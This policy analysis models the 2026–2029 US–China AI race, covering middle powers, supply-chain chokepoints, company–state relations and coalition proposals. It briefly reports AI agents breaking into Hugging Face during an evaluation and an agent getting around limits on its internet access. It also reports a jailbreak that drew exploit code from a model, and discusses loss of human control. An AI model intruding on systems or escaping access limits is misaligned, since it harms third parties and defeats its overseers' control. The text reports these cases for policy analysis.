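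Gulf states have announced far more computing capacity than they have installed. The UAE is planning a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, billed as the largest outside the United States. The agreement could permit 500,000 chips a year, but in November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for the Emirati company G42, or 7 percent of that figure. It approved the same number for Humain in Saudi Arabia. The analysis still includes the UAE as an actor because a campus of the planned size could affect who has access to good models before 2029, and because the Emirati government has real choices about whom to serve. Saudi Arabia could be added later for the same reasons.

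The EU qualifies for inclusion because of its market and its rules. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the jurisdictions they surveyed outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. They also review a dispute about whether such rules have effects beyond Europe. One view is that the effect stays local, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full European paperwork only in Europe. The other is that the effect spreads, because the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and building a separate version for each market is expensive. If the second view is right, EU decisions change what customers in Brazil can use, and the EU should have a larger part in the scenario.

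India would rank higher if the scenario measured adoption, as OpenAI's grid does. Talent is a weaker reason to include India than it appears. Indian graduates make up 28 percent of Ireland's AI workforce and 15 percent of Sweden's, but the Indian government has no quick way to bring them back, and changes in its universities would take years to affect anyone's models.

Britain's AI Security Institute has a large team of researchers and tests leading American models before and after release. Negele and colleagues estimate that the institute and its parent ministry have at least 300 people working on understanding and governing AI. The EU AI Office, which has far stronger legal powers, started with €46 million, less than half the British institute's initial £100 million. But testing is only part of verification. Almost every evaluation body in Schwab and colleagues' sample lacks the power to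 act on what it finds, and China may not accept an American ally as inspector. Britain's access to American models isn't secure either. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, though it later reversed the order. In a scenario without negotiations, Britain can be part of the background rather than a separate actor.

Russia is included because of the third outcome, although it would fail any test based on AI industry. In February 2022, just before Russian forces invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe. The United States, Britain and the EU blamed Russia. A government with that record and a large nuclear arsenal could interfere with a race it has no chance of winning, particularly if it thought the winner would be able to disarm it.

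This makes eight actors including the two rivals, or ten with Japan and Britain. If that is too many, the Netherlands and Japan can share one role as long as both would have to do the same thing under the plan, but then the scenario can't show one of them agreeing and the other refusing.

### Technical changes that would bring in other countries

The table holds only for the current way of building AI. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) argues that middle powers should base their choices on the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. When progress is fast and the premium is large, countries that control a chokepoint in the supply chain have the most bargaining power. When the premium is small, these suppliers matter less, and countries that can copy and adapt become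 worth including.

If catching up took less compute, France, South Korea and perhaps the UAE would count as model builders. Negele and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows by about a factor of three a year. If that continued, a level of ability that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁵ in three years, a twenty-seventh as much. But they also estimate that training compute grows by a factor of five a year, which would make the leaders' runs 125 times larger by then. A third country could therefore reach today's frontier with far less compute and still be far behind. That would make it an actor in a scenario that depends on a fixed level of ability, such as being able to break into a power grid, but not in one that depends on who is ahead. The signal to watch is the country's lag behind the leaders, in months, on one version of one index. A lag of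 under six months for two releases in a row would be a sensible trigger for counting it as a model builder, though any exact figure is a judgement.

**A shortage of memory or power** would change which supplier matters most, because a data centre can run only as many processors as its scarcest input allows. In a hypothetical case, there are a million processors, each needing eight memory stacks and 2 kilowatts of electricity, but only 6.4 million stacks and 1.8 gigawatts are available. That is enough power for 900,000 processors but enough memory for only 800,000. Losing a tenth of the memory would idle another 80,000 processors, whereas losing a tenth of the processors would not reduce the number running. South Korea's memory would therefore matter more at the margin than Taiwan's processors, and extra electricity in Abu Dhabi would not allow any more processors to run.

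If the available power fell to 1.2 gigawatts, only 600,000 processors could run, and countries with spare electricity would become important. The Gulf states are the obvious candidates. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, an opinion piece, names low-carbon compute as France's strength, but Europe as a whole has high electricity prices, slow permits and little spare grid capacity. A memory shortage would show up as delivery times and contract prices rising faster than those for processors, and a power shortage as finished processors sitting in storage because no site can connect them.

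**New training methods** could help countries with good researchers and few chips, such as Canada, Britain and France. *Capability club* recommends that middle powers bet on alternatives to the current approach, arguing that it may soon run into limits. So far, though, developers have increasingly trained on data that other AI systems generated and filtered, which takes a lot of compute and puts Europe at a disadvantage. If the inventors of a new method publish it, or an American company buys theirs, the owners of the largest data centres can use it at a larger scale. The country would keep its advantage only if the method remained secret or gained little from extra compute. A good sign would be a model from a third country that equals the leaders on independent tests after using, say, a tenth of their training compute, followed by a year in which the leaders fail to pull ahead again.

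**Robotics** would be a reason to include countries that make machines. *Digital swing states* lists precision hardware as Japan's contribution, and South Korea and Germany also have strong machine industries. The research group Forethought considers a more extreme version, an industrial explosion after superintelligence arrives, and thinks it unclear whether the United States or China would win it. There would then be a good case for including countries that could supply motors, sensors and machine tools to one side. This may come too late for a scenario that ends in 2029. The signal to include these countries is large orders for robots that do varied work without a human operator, as opposed to demonstrations or single-purpose factory arms.

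### Prestige and today's ranking

Prestige is a misleading guide to which countries to include. Using the G7, a list made for another purpose, would add Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom to the scenario but leave out the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the UAE. The omissions would include two of the three strongest suppliers of the chip industry outside the United States. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers* (2018) gave Australia, France, Singapore and South Korea as examples of middle powers, generally prosperous and technologically advanced. These are sensible examples for an article about how AI would affect such countries' own power and status, but a poor selection for a scenario about the supply of compute.

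Germany could matter in a scenario because of Zeiss, the optics manufacturer that supplies ASML. If Berlin were able to stop those exports, it could interrupt the supply of lithography machines without the Dutch government's cooperation. Germany has the EU's largest economy but, according to Negele and colleagues, no national AI safety institute and no part in the international network of such institutes. An analyst who chose Germany for its prestige or size would have picked the right country, but might overlook Zeiss and give Germany only a speech about AI ethics.

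Hosting an AI summit is also a weak reason to include a country. Britain held the first in 2023 and India held one in February 2026, but neither event shows that the United States or China would let the host settle a dispute between them.

The second error is to treat the result of a proper screening as permanent. Winter-Levy and his co-authors cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a bet that paid off. TSMC was founded only in 1987, so an analyst who ranked countries by chip production in 1985 and kept the list for twenty years would have left out Taiwan, home to what became the industry's most important manufacturer. The UAE has risen faster, and few people associated it with computing before it became the planned site of one of the world's largest data-centre campuses.

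Countries can also drop off the list. The Chinese company SiCarrier is reportedly trying to develop EUV lithography under the code name "Mount Everest". If Chinese factories began making chips in commercial quantities with such machines, a Dutch refusal to sell EUV machines would affect the gap between the rivals much less. The scenario could then treat the Netherlands as part of the background, while Taiwan and South Korea might remain actors.

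The analyst can handle this inside the scenario by giving each country on the reserve list an entry condition and an earliest plausible date. Saudi Arabia might enter once it has 100,000 advanced chips running, and France once its lag has stayed under six months for two releases. If a country could plausibly meet its condition before the end of 2029, the analyst writes at least one version in which it does so partway through and the other actors have to adjust. A version in which France enters in the last three months can be dropped, because the other actors would probably have no time to adjust.

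## Deciding when a company counts as a separate actor

The eight actors in the example scenario so far are all governments or, in the EU's case, a group of governments. But companies own most of what these governments are competing over. An analyst can include a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic in three ways.

The simplest of three approaches is to treat the company as part of its home state. It gets no turn of its own, and it shares or withholds a model when its government wants it to. In the second approach, the company decides what to train, when to release it and who may use it, but the state can veto some of these decisions. The analyst records which ones the state can block, how fast, and what would prompt it to do so. In the third, the company is independent. Its government can bargain with it, buy from it or slowly pass a law, but cannot stop it before the scenario ends.

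### The test

Three questions help decide whether to treat a company as a separate actor. Does the company control something that the state cannot quickly command? Do the company and the state want different things? Has the company acted on that difference, at some disadvantage to itself?

Whether a state can control a company depends on what the state wants from it. A government can halt a service in an afternoon by sending a letter. It cannot get a better model that way, because building one takes months of work by researchers who are free to resign. If it seized a developer's computers, it would have the current model but probably not the next one.

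Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a clear American case for the other two questions. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026 and that Anthropic sued. The lost contract and the lawsuit are much stronger evidence that Anthropic acts separately from the government than a statement of principle would have been.

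If the answer to the first question is no, the analyst can treat the company as part of its home state. If the company controls something important but has never defied its government, it belongs on the reserve list and enters the scenario only if the two have a serious quarrel. If all three answers are yes, the company is a separate actor, and the analyst then asks whether the state could block a particular move in time. A state may be able to veto a company's sales abroad but not its decisions about how to train its models.

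### June 2026, day by day

In June 2026 the US government and two developers responded to one another's moves in quick succession. The dispute began with Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Since April, Anthropic had given about 50 organisations an early version, Mythos Preview, through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could find and repair such flaws first.

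On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, after weeks of work with the US government. Winter-Levy and his co-authors count fifteen partner countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reports that the Financial Times named fourteen, including France, India, Japan and South Korea. Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that asks companies to submit their most powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences for AI models.

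On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners, and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) to block dangerous uses. The next day Anthropic called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks.

The government used such a power two days later. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

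Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. With it, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, called the flaws minor and objected that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. The Pentagon's chief information officer replied on 13 June that national security mattered more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation".

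Two weeks of bargaining followed. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. On 26 June, Commerce allowed about 100 American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The licence waiver also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Tech Policy Press.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 partners. Accounts differ on the government's role. OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request and shared the partners' names with officials. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, writes that Washington approved the partners, and Winter-Levy and his co-authors write that the government barred a public release.

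The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes their access as still under discussion with the government. OpenAI made its model generally available later in July, after the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated it, according to Quartz (2026).

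### What an analyst would have predicted

| Event | Company as part of the state | Company under a state veto | Independent company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June: Anthropic extends access abroad | Only as American policy | Yes, if officials do not object | Yes |
| 12 June: Commerce sends an order | No order needed | Yes, if officials see a danger | Possible, with little effect |
| 12 June: Anthropic obeys at once | Yes | Yes | No |
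| 12 June: Anthropic objects in public | No | Yes | Yes |
| 26 June: OpenAI limits its release | Yes | Yes, for fear of a block | Only for its own reasons |
| 30 June: Commerce lifts the controls after Anthropic makes changes | No bargaining | Yes | No controls to lift |

An analyst who treated Anthropic and the American state as one actor could not account for a public objection or for the bargaining, and would have missed the shutdown for American customers. The analyst could still plausibly explain the wider access of 2 June and the cut-off of 12 June as the government changing its mind.

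Treating Anthropic as independent of the US government would have been correct until the evening of 12 June. That day, Anthropic obeyed a Commerce Department order that it thought was wrong and had legal arguments against, even though it was already suing the Pentagon over another matter. Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. Harvard Law Review saw an exemption for widely distributed software as a plausible way out for Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the government's authority plausible and the facts unclear.

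The veto version fits best, although few analysts would have written it correctly on 2 June, when the president had just disclaimed any licensing power. The power came from export control law. Just Security explains that Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence, and has done so fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none. To work out what a government could veto, analysts should therefore check its older powers as well as its AI policy, and how many officials must agree to use them.

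A veto can change what companies do even before anyone uses it. In a hypothetical case, a release is worth 10 to a company, a forced recall would leave it 15 worse off than no release, and the delay from asking for approval first would reduce the release's value by 3. If the chance of a recall is *p*, releasing without asking is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 15*p*, or 10 − 25*p*. Asking first is worth 7, assuming approval is certain, so the company asks if *p* exceeds 12 percent. OpenAI's explanation of its limited release fits this reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the limited release the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks" and added that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

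### What companies decided for themselves

Companies made other decisions in 2026 without any known government order. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It stopped training its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access. That same week, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The conflict between OpenAI's decision and the president's position is a reason to count the company as an actor separate from the American state.

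The August pause was short, and a company whose software has broken into someone else's systems has legal as well as moral reasons to stop. Still, OpenAI showed that it could interrupt a large part of the American effort for weeks by its own choice. It is much less certain that OpenAI would pause for a year with a Chinese developer close behind.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The other two need rivals or governments to agree. In a scenario, then, a company can admit evaluators on its own turn, but an industry-wide slowdown takes several actors.

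Some of OpenAI's agreements with foreign governments depend heavily on Washington, even though they look like diplomacy by a company. In July 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with Britain that is not legally binding. It presented its data-centre project in the United Arab Emirates, announced that May, as coordinated with the US government. OpenAI can propose such a project to Abu Dhabi, but the US Commerce Department decides how large it becomes because the chips need American export licences.

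The White House accord of 29 September is harder to interpret, and it is only weak evidence that the companies are independent of the government. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The companies' signatures suggest some independence, because a government that could command all six probably wouldn't have needed them. But their executives had watched the events of June and may have signed to avoid something worse.

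An analyst learns more from how the companies differ. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft were giving officials early access to their models even before the June executive order, while Meta held out, according to New York Times reporting cited in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. A scenario that combines them into one actor called "American companies" cannot represent that difference.

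A company's status can also change during a scenario. On 30 June, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, dedicated staff, and computing power for tests and research. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The executive order had said the government would not require approval. Anthropic had less freedom over its releases at the end of June than at the start, and a scenario that runs to 2029 should allow for further changes in either direction.

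### Chinese developers

Most leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, are private companies that want customers and good chips much as American ones do. Beijing influences them largely through permissions. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion. Regulators can also stop deals. In 2020 they halted the finance company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to start. That year they also added recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok.

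The Chinese government and Chinese AI companies want different things. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying an Nvidia processor designed for the Chinese market. The companies wanted the chips, but the government wanted them to use domestic ones. However, no major Chinese developer is known to have fought its government in court over AI, as Anthropic has in the United States.

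The sensible default is therefore to treat the company as subject to a government veto that is broader and less predictable than Washington's. Outsiders would probably not see most disputes between the company and the government, so a lack of reported disputes is weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be in the United States.

Publishing a model's weights weakens Beijing's control, since officials can forbid a release beforehand but cannot undo it. They may accept this because China gains influence when foreign companies depend on Chinese models.

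An open-weight model gives other governments some protection against losing access. A ministry in Seoul that relied on Fable 5 lost it in one evening in June. Washington could not have switched off an open-weight model running on the ministry's own servers. But the ministry would still need chips to run it and would have no right to the next version, which the developer or Beijing might decide to keep closed.

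### How far open-weight models lag

The value of that insurance depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index with 58, about 12 points above the score Xiaomi reported for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the highest-scoring open-weight model. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average, but that estimate dates from October 2025. For a scenario starting at the end of 2026, analysts could reasonably test lags of three, six and twelve months to see whether the advice changes.

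The lag can be zero for particular abilities. Anthropic tested whether eight other models could reproduce the exploit from Amazon's report, and all of them did, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small model Haiku 4.5. If that is right, cutting off Fable 5 did not keep this ability from anyone. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself while trying to get its product back on sale.

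On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027), and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. On that estimate, an American veto on foreign access to today's Mythos and its advanced cyber abilities would become much less effective early in the example scenario. Washington could still restrict whatever the leading developers built next, and Winter-Levy and his co-authors treat tightly restricted access as one of the futures that middle powers should prepare for.

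### Cloud and chip companies

Amazon's part in the June episode is a good reason to treat cloud companies as actors. Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells access to its models and develops competing ones. The Commerce Department acted after Amazon and other companies warned it about the jailbreak, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Public evidence does not settle whether Amazon had any motive beyond security. A scenario with only Washington and Anthropic would leave out the companies that gave the warning.

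By the end of June, Amazon was also helping Anthropic, Microsoft and Google draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If the government adopted such a scale, an analyst could define the trigger for a veto as a score instead of guessing how alarmed a Commerce official would be.

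Cloud companies also own data centres that no government could replace quickly, and they can choose which developers get processors first. An analyst who gives a cloud company that choice in a scenario should check whether the company has ever allocated processors against its government's wishes. If it hasn't, it can start on the reserve list.

Nvidia has a stronger claim to be a separate actor. It wants to sell processors in China, which many officials in Washington oppose. The US government has required licences to export its best processors there since 2022, and the company has lobbied hard against the restrictions. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of one of them, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Nvidia cannot override an export ban, but it may be able to persuade a president to relax one. A scenario that treats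 chip policy as fixed leaves out that possibility.

### Adding companies to the example scenario

In the example scenario, OpenAI and Anthropic are separate actors because both can pause training without Washington's permission, although Washington can block their foreign sales. The Chinese developers can share one role because Beijing can veto their decisions, unless the plan depends on a particular developer continuing to publish its weights. Nvidia is also a separate actor if the plan relies on chip controls lasting until 2029. TSMC and ASML can be grouped with their home governments, since the scenario covers only whether their exports continue.

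A British official might use a scenario to decide whether hospitals should run on an American model. If the analyst has treated the developer and the US government as one actor, the hospitals can lose access only through a change in US policy. The scenario then leaves out a pause ordered by the developer itself or a dispute between the developer and the Pentagon, so the official may buy too little backup. Role-play can hide the same risks, because teams playing companies tend to side with their governments.

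An analyst who separates the two completely makes the opposite mistake. The official might negotiate a contract with Anthropic that guarantees access for five years and assume that access is secure. Under the June order, Anthropic would have had to suspend the hospitals' service that evening despite the contract.

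## Setting out who depends on whom and who might join forces

Neither Anthropic nor the US Commerce Department depends much on Britain, so British ministers would have little to threaten in return if either cut off British hospitals from American models. South Korea also uses American models, but American data centres need Korean memory chips. An analyst can record such differences in a dependence table and use it to judge which threats a government could carry out without serious harm to itself, and which governments have reason to act together.

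### Drawing a dependence table

Each row names a buyer and a supplier, what the buyer gets, how long replacing it would take, and what the buyer could do in return. Each pair of countries gets two rows, because you can infer little about the American need for Korean memory from South Korea's need for American processors. Eight governments make 8 × 7 = 56 possible rows, but most stay blank because most pairs trade nothing that affects the scenario's outcomes.

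These six rows belong to the example scenario, which ends in 2029. The replacement times are judgements, and an engineer or trade official should check them.

| Buyer | Supplier | What it supplies | Time to replace | Likely retaliation and its cost to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Taiwan | Processors | Several years | Less military support, which Taiwan could not get elsewhere |
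| United States | South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Two to four years, with Micron covering part | Tariffs, and conditions on licences for processors |
| China | Netherlands | Lithography machines and servicing | Beyond 2029 for EUV | Curbs on critical minerals; ASML also loses sales |
| South Korea | United States | Processors and closed models | Years for processors, weeks for a weaker open-weight model | Less memory for American data centres |
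| United Arab Emirates | United States | Processors | Years, with Chinese processors covering part | Less Emirati money for American projects |
| United Kingdom | United States | Closed models | Weeks, for a weaker open-weight model | An end to joint testing, a minor loss for Washington |

The last column needs the most care, because governments rarely announce how they would retaliate. Brookings expects Washington to react even if middle powers are careful about how they present their efforts to become less dependent. Washington might attach conditions to processor licences, tighten the rules on how customers use cloud services, put pressure on military allies, or use the national-security tariff law that covers chips and chipmaking machines. Japan would be vulnerable to several of these measures. Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories,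 but it plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia processors that remain subject to American rules.

Some forms of retaliation also take effect faster than others. A halt to Korean memory exports would only slow the growth of American data centres, while Korean ministries could lose access to closed models the same day. South Korea may be in the stronger position over three years but the weaker one in the first month, when its government would have to decide whether to hold out.

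Sometimes the threat of retaliation comes from a third country. The Dutch government limited exports to China under American pressure, so it had to compare how China would respond if sales stopped with how the United States would respond if they continued. The row for China and the Netherlands therefore needs a note about the United States.

A table that lists only famous chokepoints will miss some dependencies. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) reports that Germany and South Korea purify about 69 percent of the silicon for China, even though China is the largest source of the raw material.

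### Why leverage shrinks

In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. South Korea learned from the restrictions which supplies it needed to replace, and responded by building up its own producers. Liu uses the case to warn against turning ordinary trade into a weapon.

A supplier loses most of its leverage well before the buyer has finished building a substitute. Suppose a buyer would lose 10 a month if completely cut off, and needs 36 months to build a full substitute, adding the same capacity each month. If the supplier stops deliveries in month *t*, the buyer's total loss until the substitute is complete is 10 × (36 − *t*)²/72. The loss is 180 if deliveries stop at the start, 80 if they stop after one year and 20 if they stop after two.

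Now suppose the supplier demands a concession that would cost the buyer 50. During the first year the buyer should give in, but from about month 17 it does better to refuse, even though its own factories still cover less than half of its needs. An entry of "three years to replace" in the table therefore does not mean that the supplier has three years of bargaining power.

The decline is slower if the supplier keeps improving its product. A Chinese copy of today's EUV machine would be worth less if ASML already had a better one. The decline is faster if the supplier makes threats in public, because the buyer then has a reason to start building its own at once. A government that wants to use a chokepoint in 2029 therefore has good reason to say little about it in 2027. Brookings goes further and advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to treat these positions as a means of pressure at all.

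### Backing one superpower

In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025) ask what governments would do if no international agreement stopped dangerous AI development. Once AI systems do most AI research, the country with the best system also improves its AI fastest, so its lead grows until it has a decisive strategic advantage. They expect the superpowers to race for that advantage, with three possible endings: one superpower dominates everyone else, a superpower that is about to lose attacks the leader, or humans lose control of the AI.

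In their account, middle powers can do little about this. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a programme by withholding supplies, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains in "a handful of years". A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but it would struggle to define which research would trigger a strike and would have no smaller step to take first, so the threat would not be very credible.

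The remaining option is the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes that superpower wins. The wager succeeds only if the patron develops the strongest AI first, keeps control of it, avoids a war with its rival, and afterwards respects its ally's sovereignty. If the chances of meeting these conditions are 60, 80, 80 and 70 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones are met, the wager has a 27 percent chance of success.

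A neutral country also suffers if there is a war or if humans lose control, and it needs whoever wins to leave it alone. If the chance of that last condition is 40 percent, neutrality succeeds about 26 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4), about the same as the wager. This assumes that a superpower would not spare its defeated rival's allies. The choice depends mostly on how much better a winner would treat its allies than bystanders. *Capability club*, from ECFR, gives some reason to doubt that allies would fare much better, since the United States has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, one of its closest allies.

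The claim that suppliers can only delay a race depends on how long the race lasts. If a superpower needs four years to replace a supplier, the delay is nearly as good as a veto in a race that would otherwise end in two years, but only a nuisance in one that lasts fifteen.

A supplier that wants to slow the whole race, rather than help one side win, must also withhold supplies from both superpowers and accept retaliation from both. No country on the list looks able to withstand that alone.

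Amadori and colleagues don't forecast in detail what happens if AI progress levels off first. The wager would have lower stakes in that case, since no patron could overpower everyone. They still warn that middle powers would lose diplomatic weight if American or Chinese companies automated large parts of their economies.

### A coalition to penalise dangerous development

A follow-up paper by the same researchers proposes that middle powers avoid the wager by signing a binding treaty to prevent superintelligence, without waiting for the United States or China. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty and restrict imports of their AI services. If a country continued dangerous research, members would jointly impose stricter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could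 treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), puts the United States and China in the lead and makes them the first members of its governing council, on the grounds that no AI agreement can work without them. The middle-power coalition would borrow verification rules from that draft and add penalties meant to make the superpowers join.

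The coalition's treaty would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. The table below shows whether several groups would meet these thresholds, using rounded 2025 figures and GDP at market exchange rates. The EU has 17 percent of world GDP and 440 million people. Japan has 3.7 percent of world GDP, India 3.5, Britain 3.4, Canada 1.9, and South Korea and Australia 1.6 each. World population is 8.2 billion.

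| Signatories | Share of GDP | Share of population | Treaty takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | 29 percent | 9 percent | No |
| The same six and India | 33 percent | 27 percent | Yes |
| EU and India only | 20.5 percent | 23 percent | Yes, narrowly |
| India and the six without the EU | 16 percent | 22 percent | No |
| Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | 7 percent | 3 percent | No |

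Population is the threshold the rich democracies fail to meet. They have about 750 million people and need 1.64 billion. Measuring GDP by purchasing power lowers their share to about 23 percent, which still meets the GDP threshold. Adding India alone would close the population gap. Without India, they would need roughly the combined populations of Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh.

The EU is as necessary as India within this group, because without it the others have enough people but too little GDP. Either could therefore block the treaty by refusing to sign, or demand concessions for joining. An analyst who gives "the coalition" a single team or a single decision would miss this.

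The last row of the table poses the biggest problem for the proposal. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could greatly slow the supply of AI chips, but they fall far short of both thresholds. The EU and India could bring the treaty into force without South Korea, which makes memory, or Taiwan, which makes processors. The rule measures the size of the signatories' markets, which makes sense for sanctions and import restrictions but is a poor measure of how much they can slow a training run. A third condition, such as a minimum share of the world's memory or processor production, would fix that, but it would give a few suppliers a veto.

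Acting together is supposed to spread the retaliation across all the members. However, Washington could still offer Japan or Britain separate terms for leaving, and the first version of the proposal has no specific remedy for this. Heavy penalties for defectors might help, though they would also make governments more reluctant to sign.

Its supporters concede that timing is critical. A superpower that thinks it is a year or two from total victory might accept even complete isolation. In the example scenario, a treaty that takes effect in 2027 could affect investment plans, while one that takes effect in late 2029 would leave members with few options short of invoking the self-defence clause.

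### Trading help for access

In one essay, Forethought starts from a similar fear. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, which might leave the United States with 99 percent of world GDP. But the United States still has to beat China and needs its allies' chips and machines to do so. Forethought therefore advises countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help the Americans in return for guaranteed access to the best AI, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces.

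They could strengthen the bargain by hosting secure data centres, buying shares in the leading developers, and using so much American AI that a cut-off would hurt the sellers as well. Forethought does not recommend trying to build frontier models.

Access might be enough to keep these countries prosperous. AI needs factories, skilled workers, suppliers and trusted brands to create value, and most of those are outside the United States. Suppose AI companies kept 30 percent of the gains and 60 percent of the rest went abroad. Other countries would receive 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. If AI companies kept 90 percent, that share would fall to 6 percent. The plan's economic promise thus depends heavily on several developers competing on price.

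To make Washington honour the bargain, middle powers would need an alternative. Forethought sees China as the only serious one and argues that they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment there instead if the United States refuses them access. Forethought admits that this is far outside what politicians would consider today. The dependence table shows why for South Korea and Taiwan, which would be trading a problem with AI access for the loss of their main military protector. The threat is somewhat more believable from a country with fewer security ties to Washington, but few such countries make anything the American AI industry can't do without.

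China would also have to want the deal. If Washington and Beijing agreed that neither would share its most dangerous models, a middle power would gain nothing by threatening to change sides. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the two governments have at least discussed an emergency channel for AI incidents, though it was not yet working in mid-November.

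For a later stage, Forethought suggests that allies demand the means to destroy American data centres if the United States withdraws access. It also suggests they insist on a superintelligence that refuses to attack or dominate other countries. Forethought acknowledges that this promise would bind only if the United States could not retrain, replace or switch off the system, which amounts to a permanent transfer of power to an AI. Nobody knows how to verify such an arrangement either.

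The order of the stages matters because middle powers lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead. They should ask for the refusal early, while Washington still needs them, but that is also when American officials are least likely to take the request seriously. Forethought also lists downsides of its own plan, including a greater risk of war between more powerful states and, if middle powers recognize the importance of superintelligence, a faster race.

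### Specialising, pooling and hedging

Chatham House describes four routes (specialise, align, share and hedge) and the conditions that suit each. Specialising suits countries with an existing industrial strength that they can protect from foreign buyers. Aligning with a superpower suits countries with serious security threats or little technical capacity, but they run the risk that the superpower will become unwilling or unable to provide access. The UAE aligned from a strong position, trading capital and energy for American chips and models.

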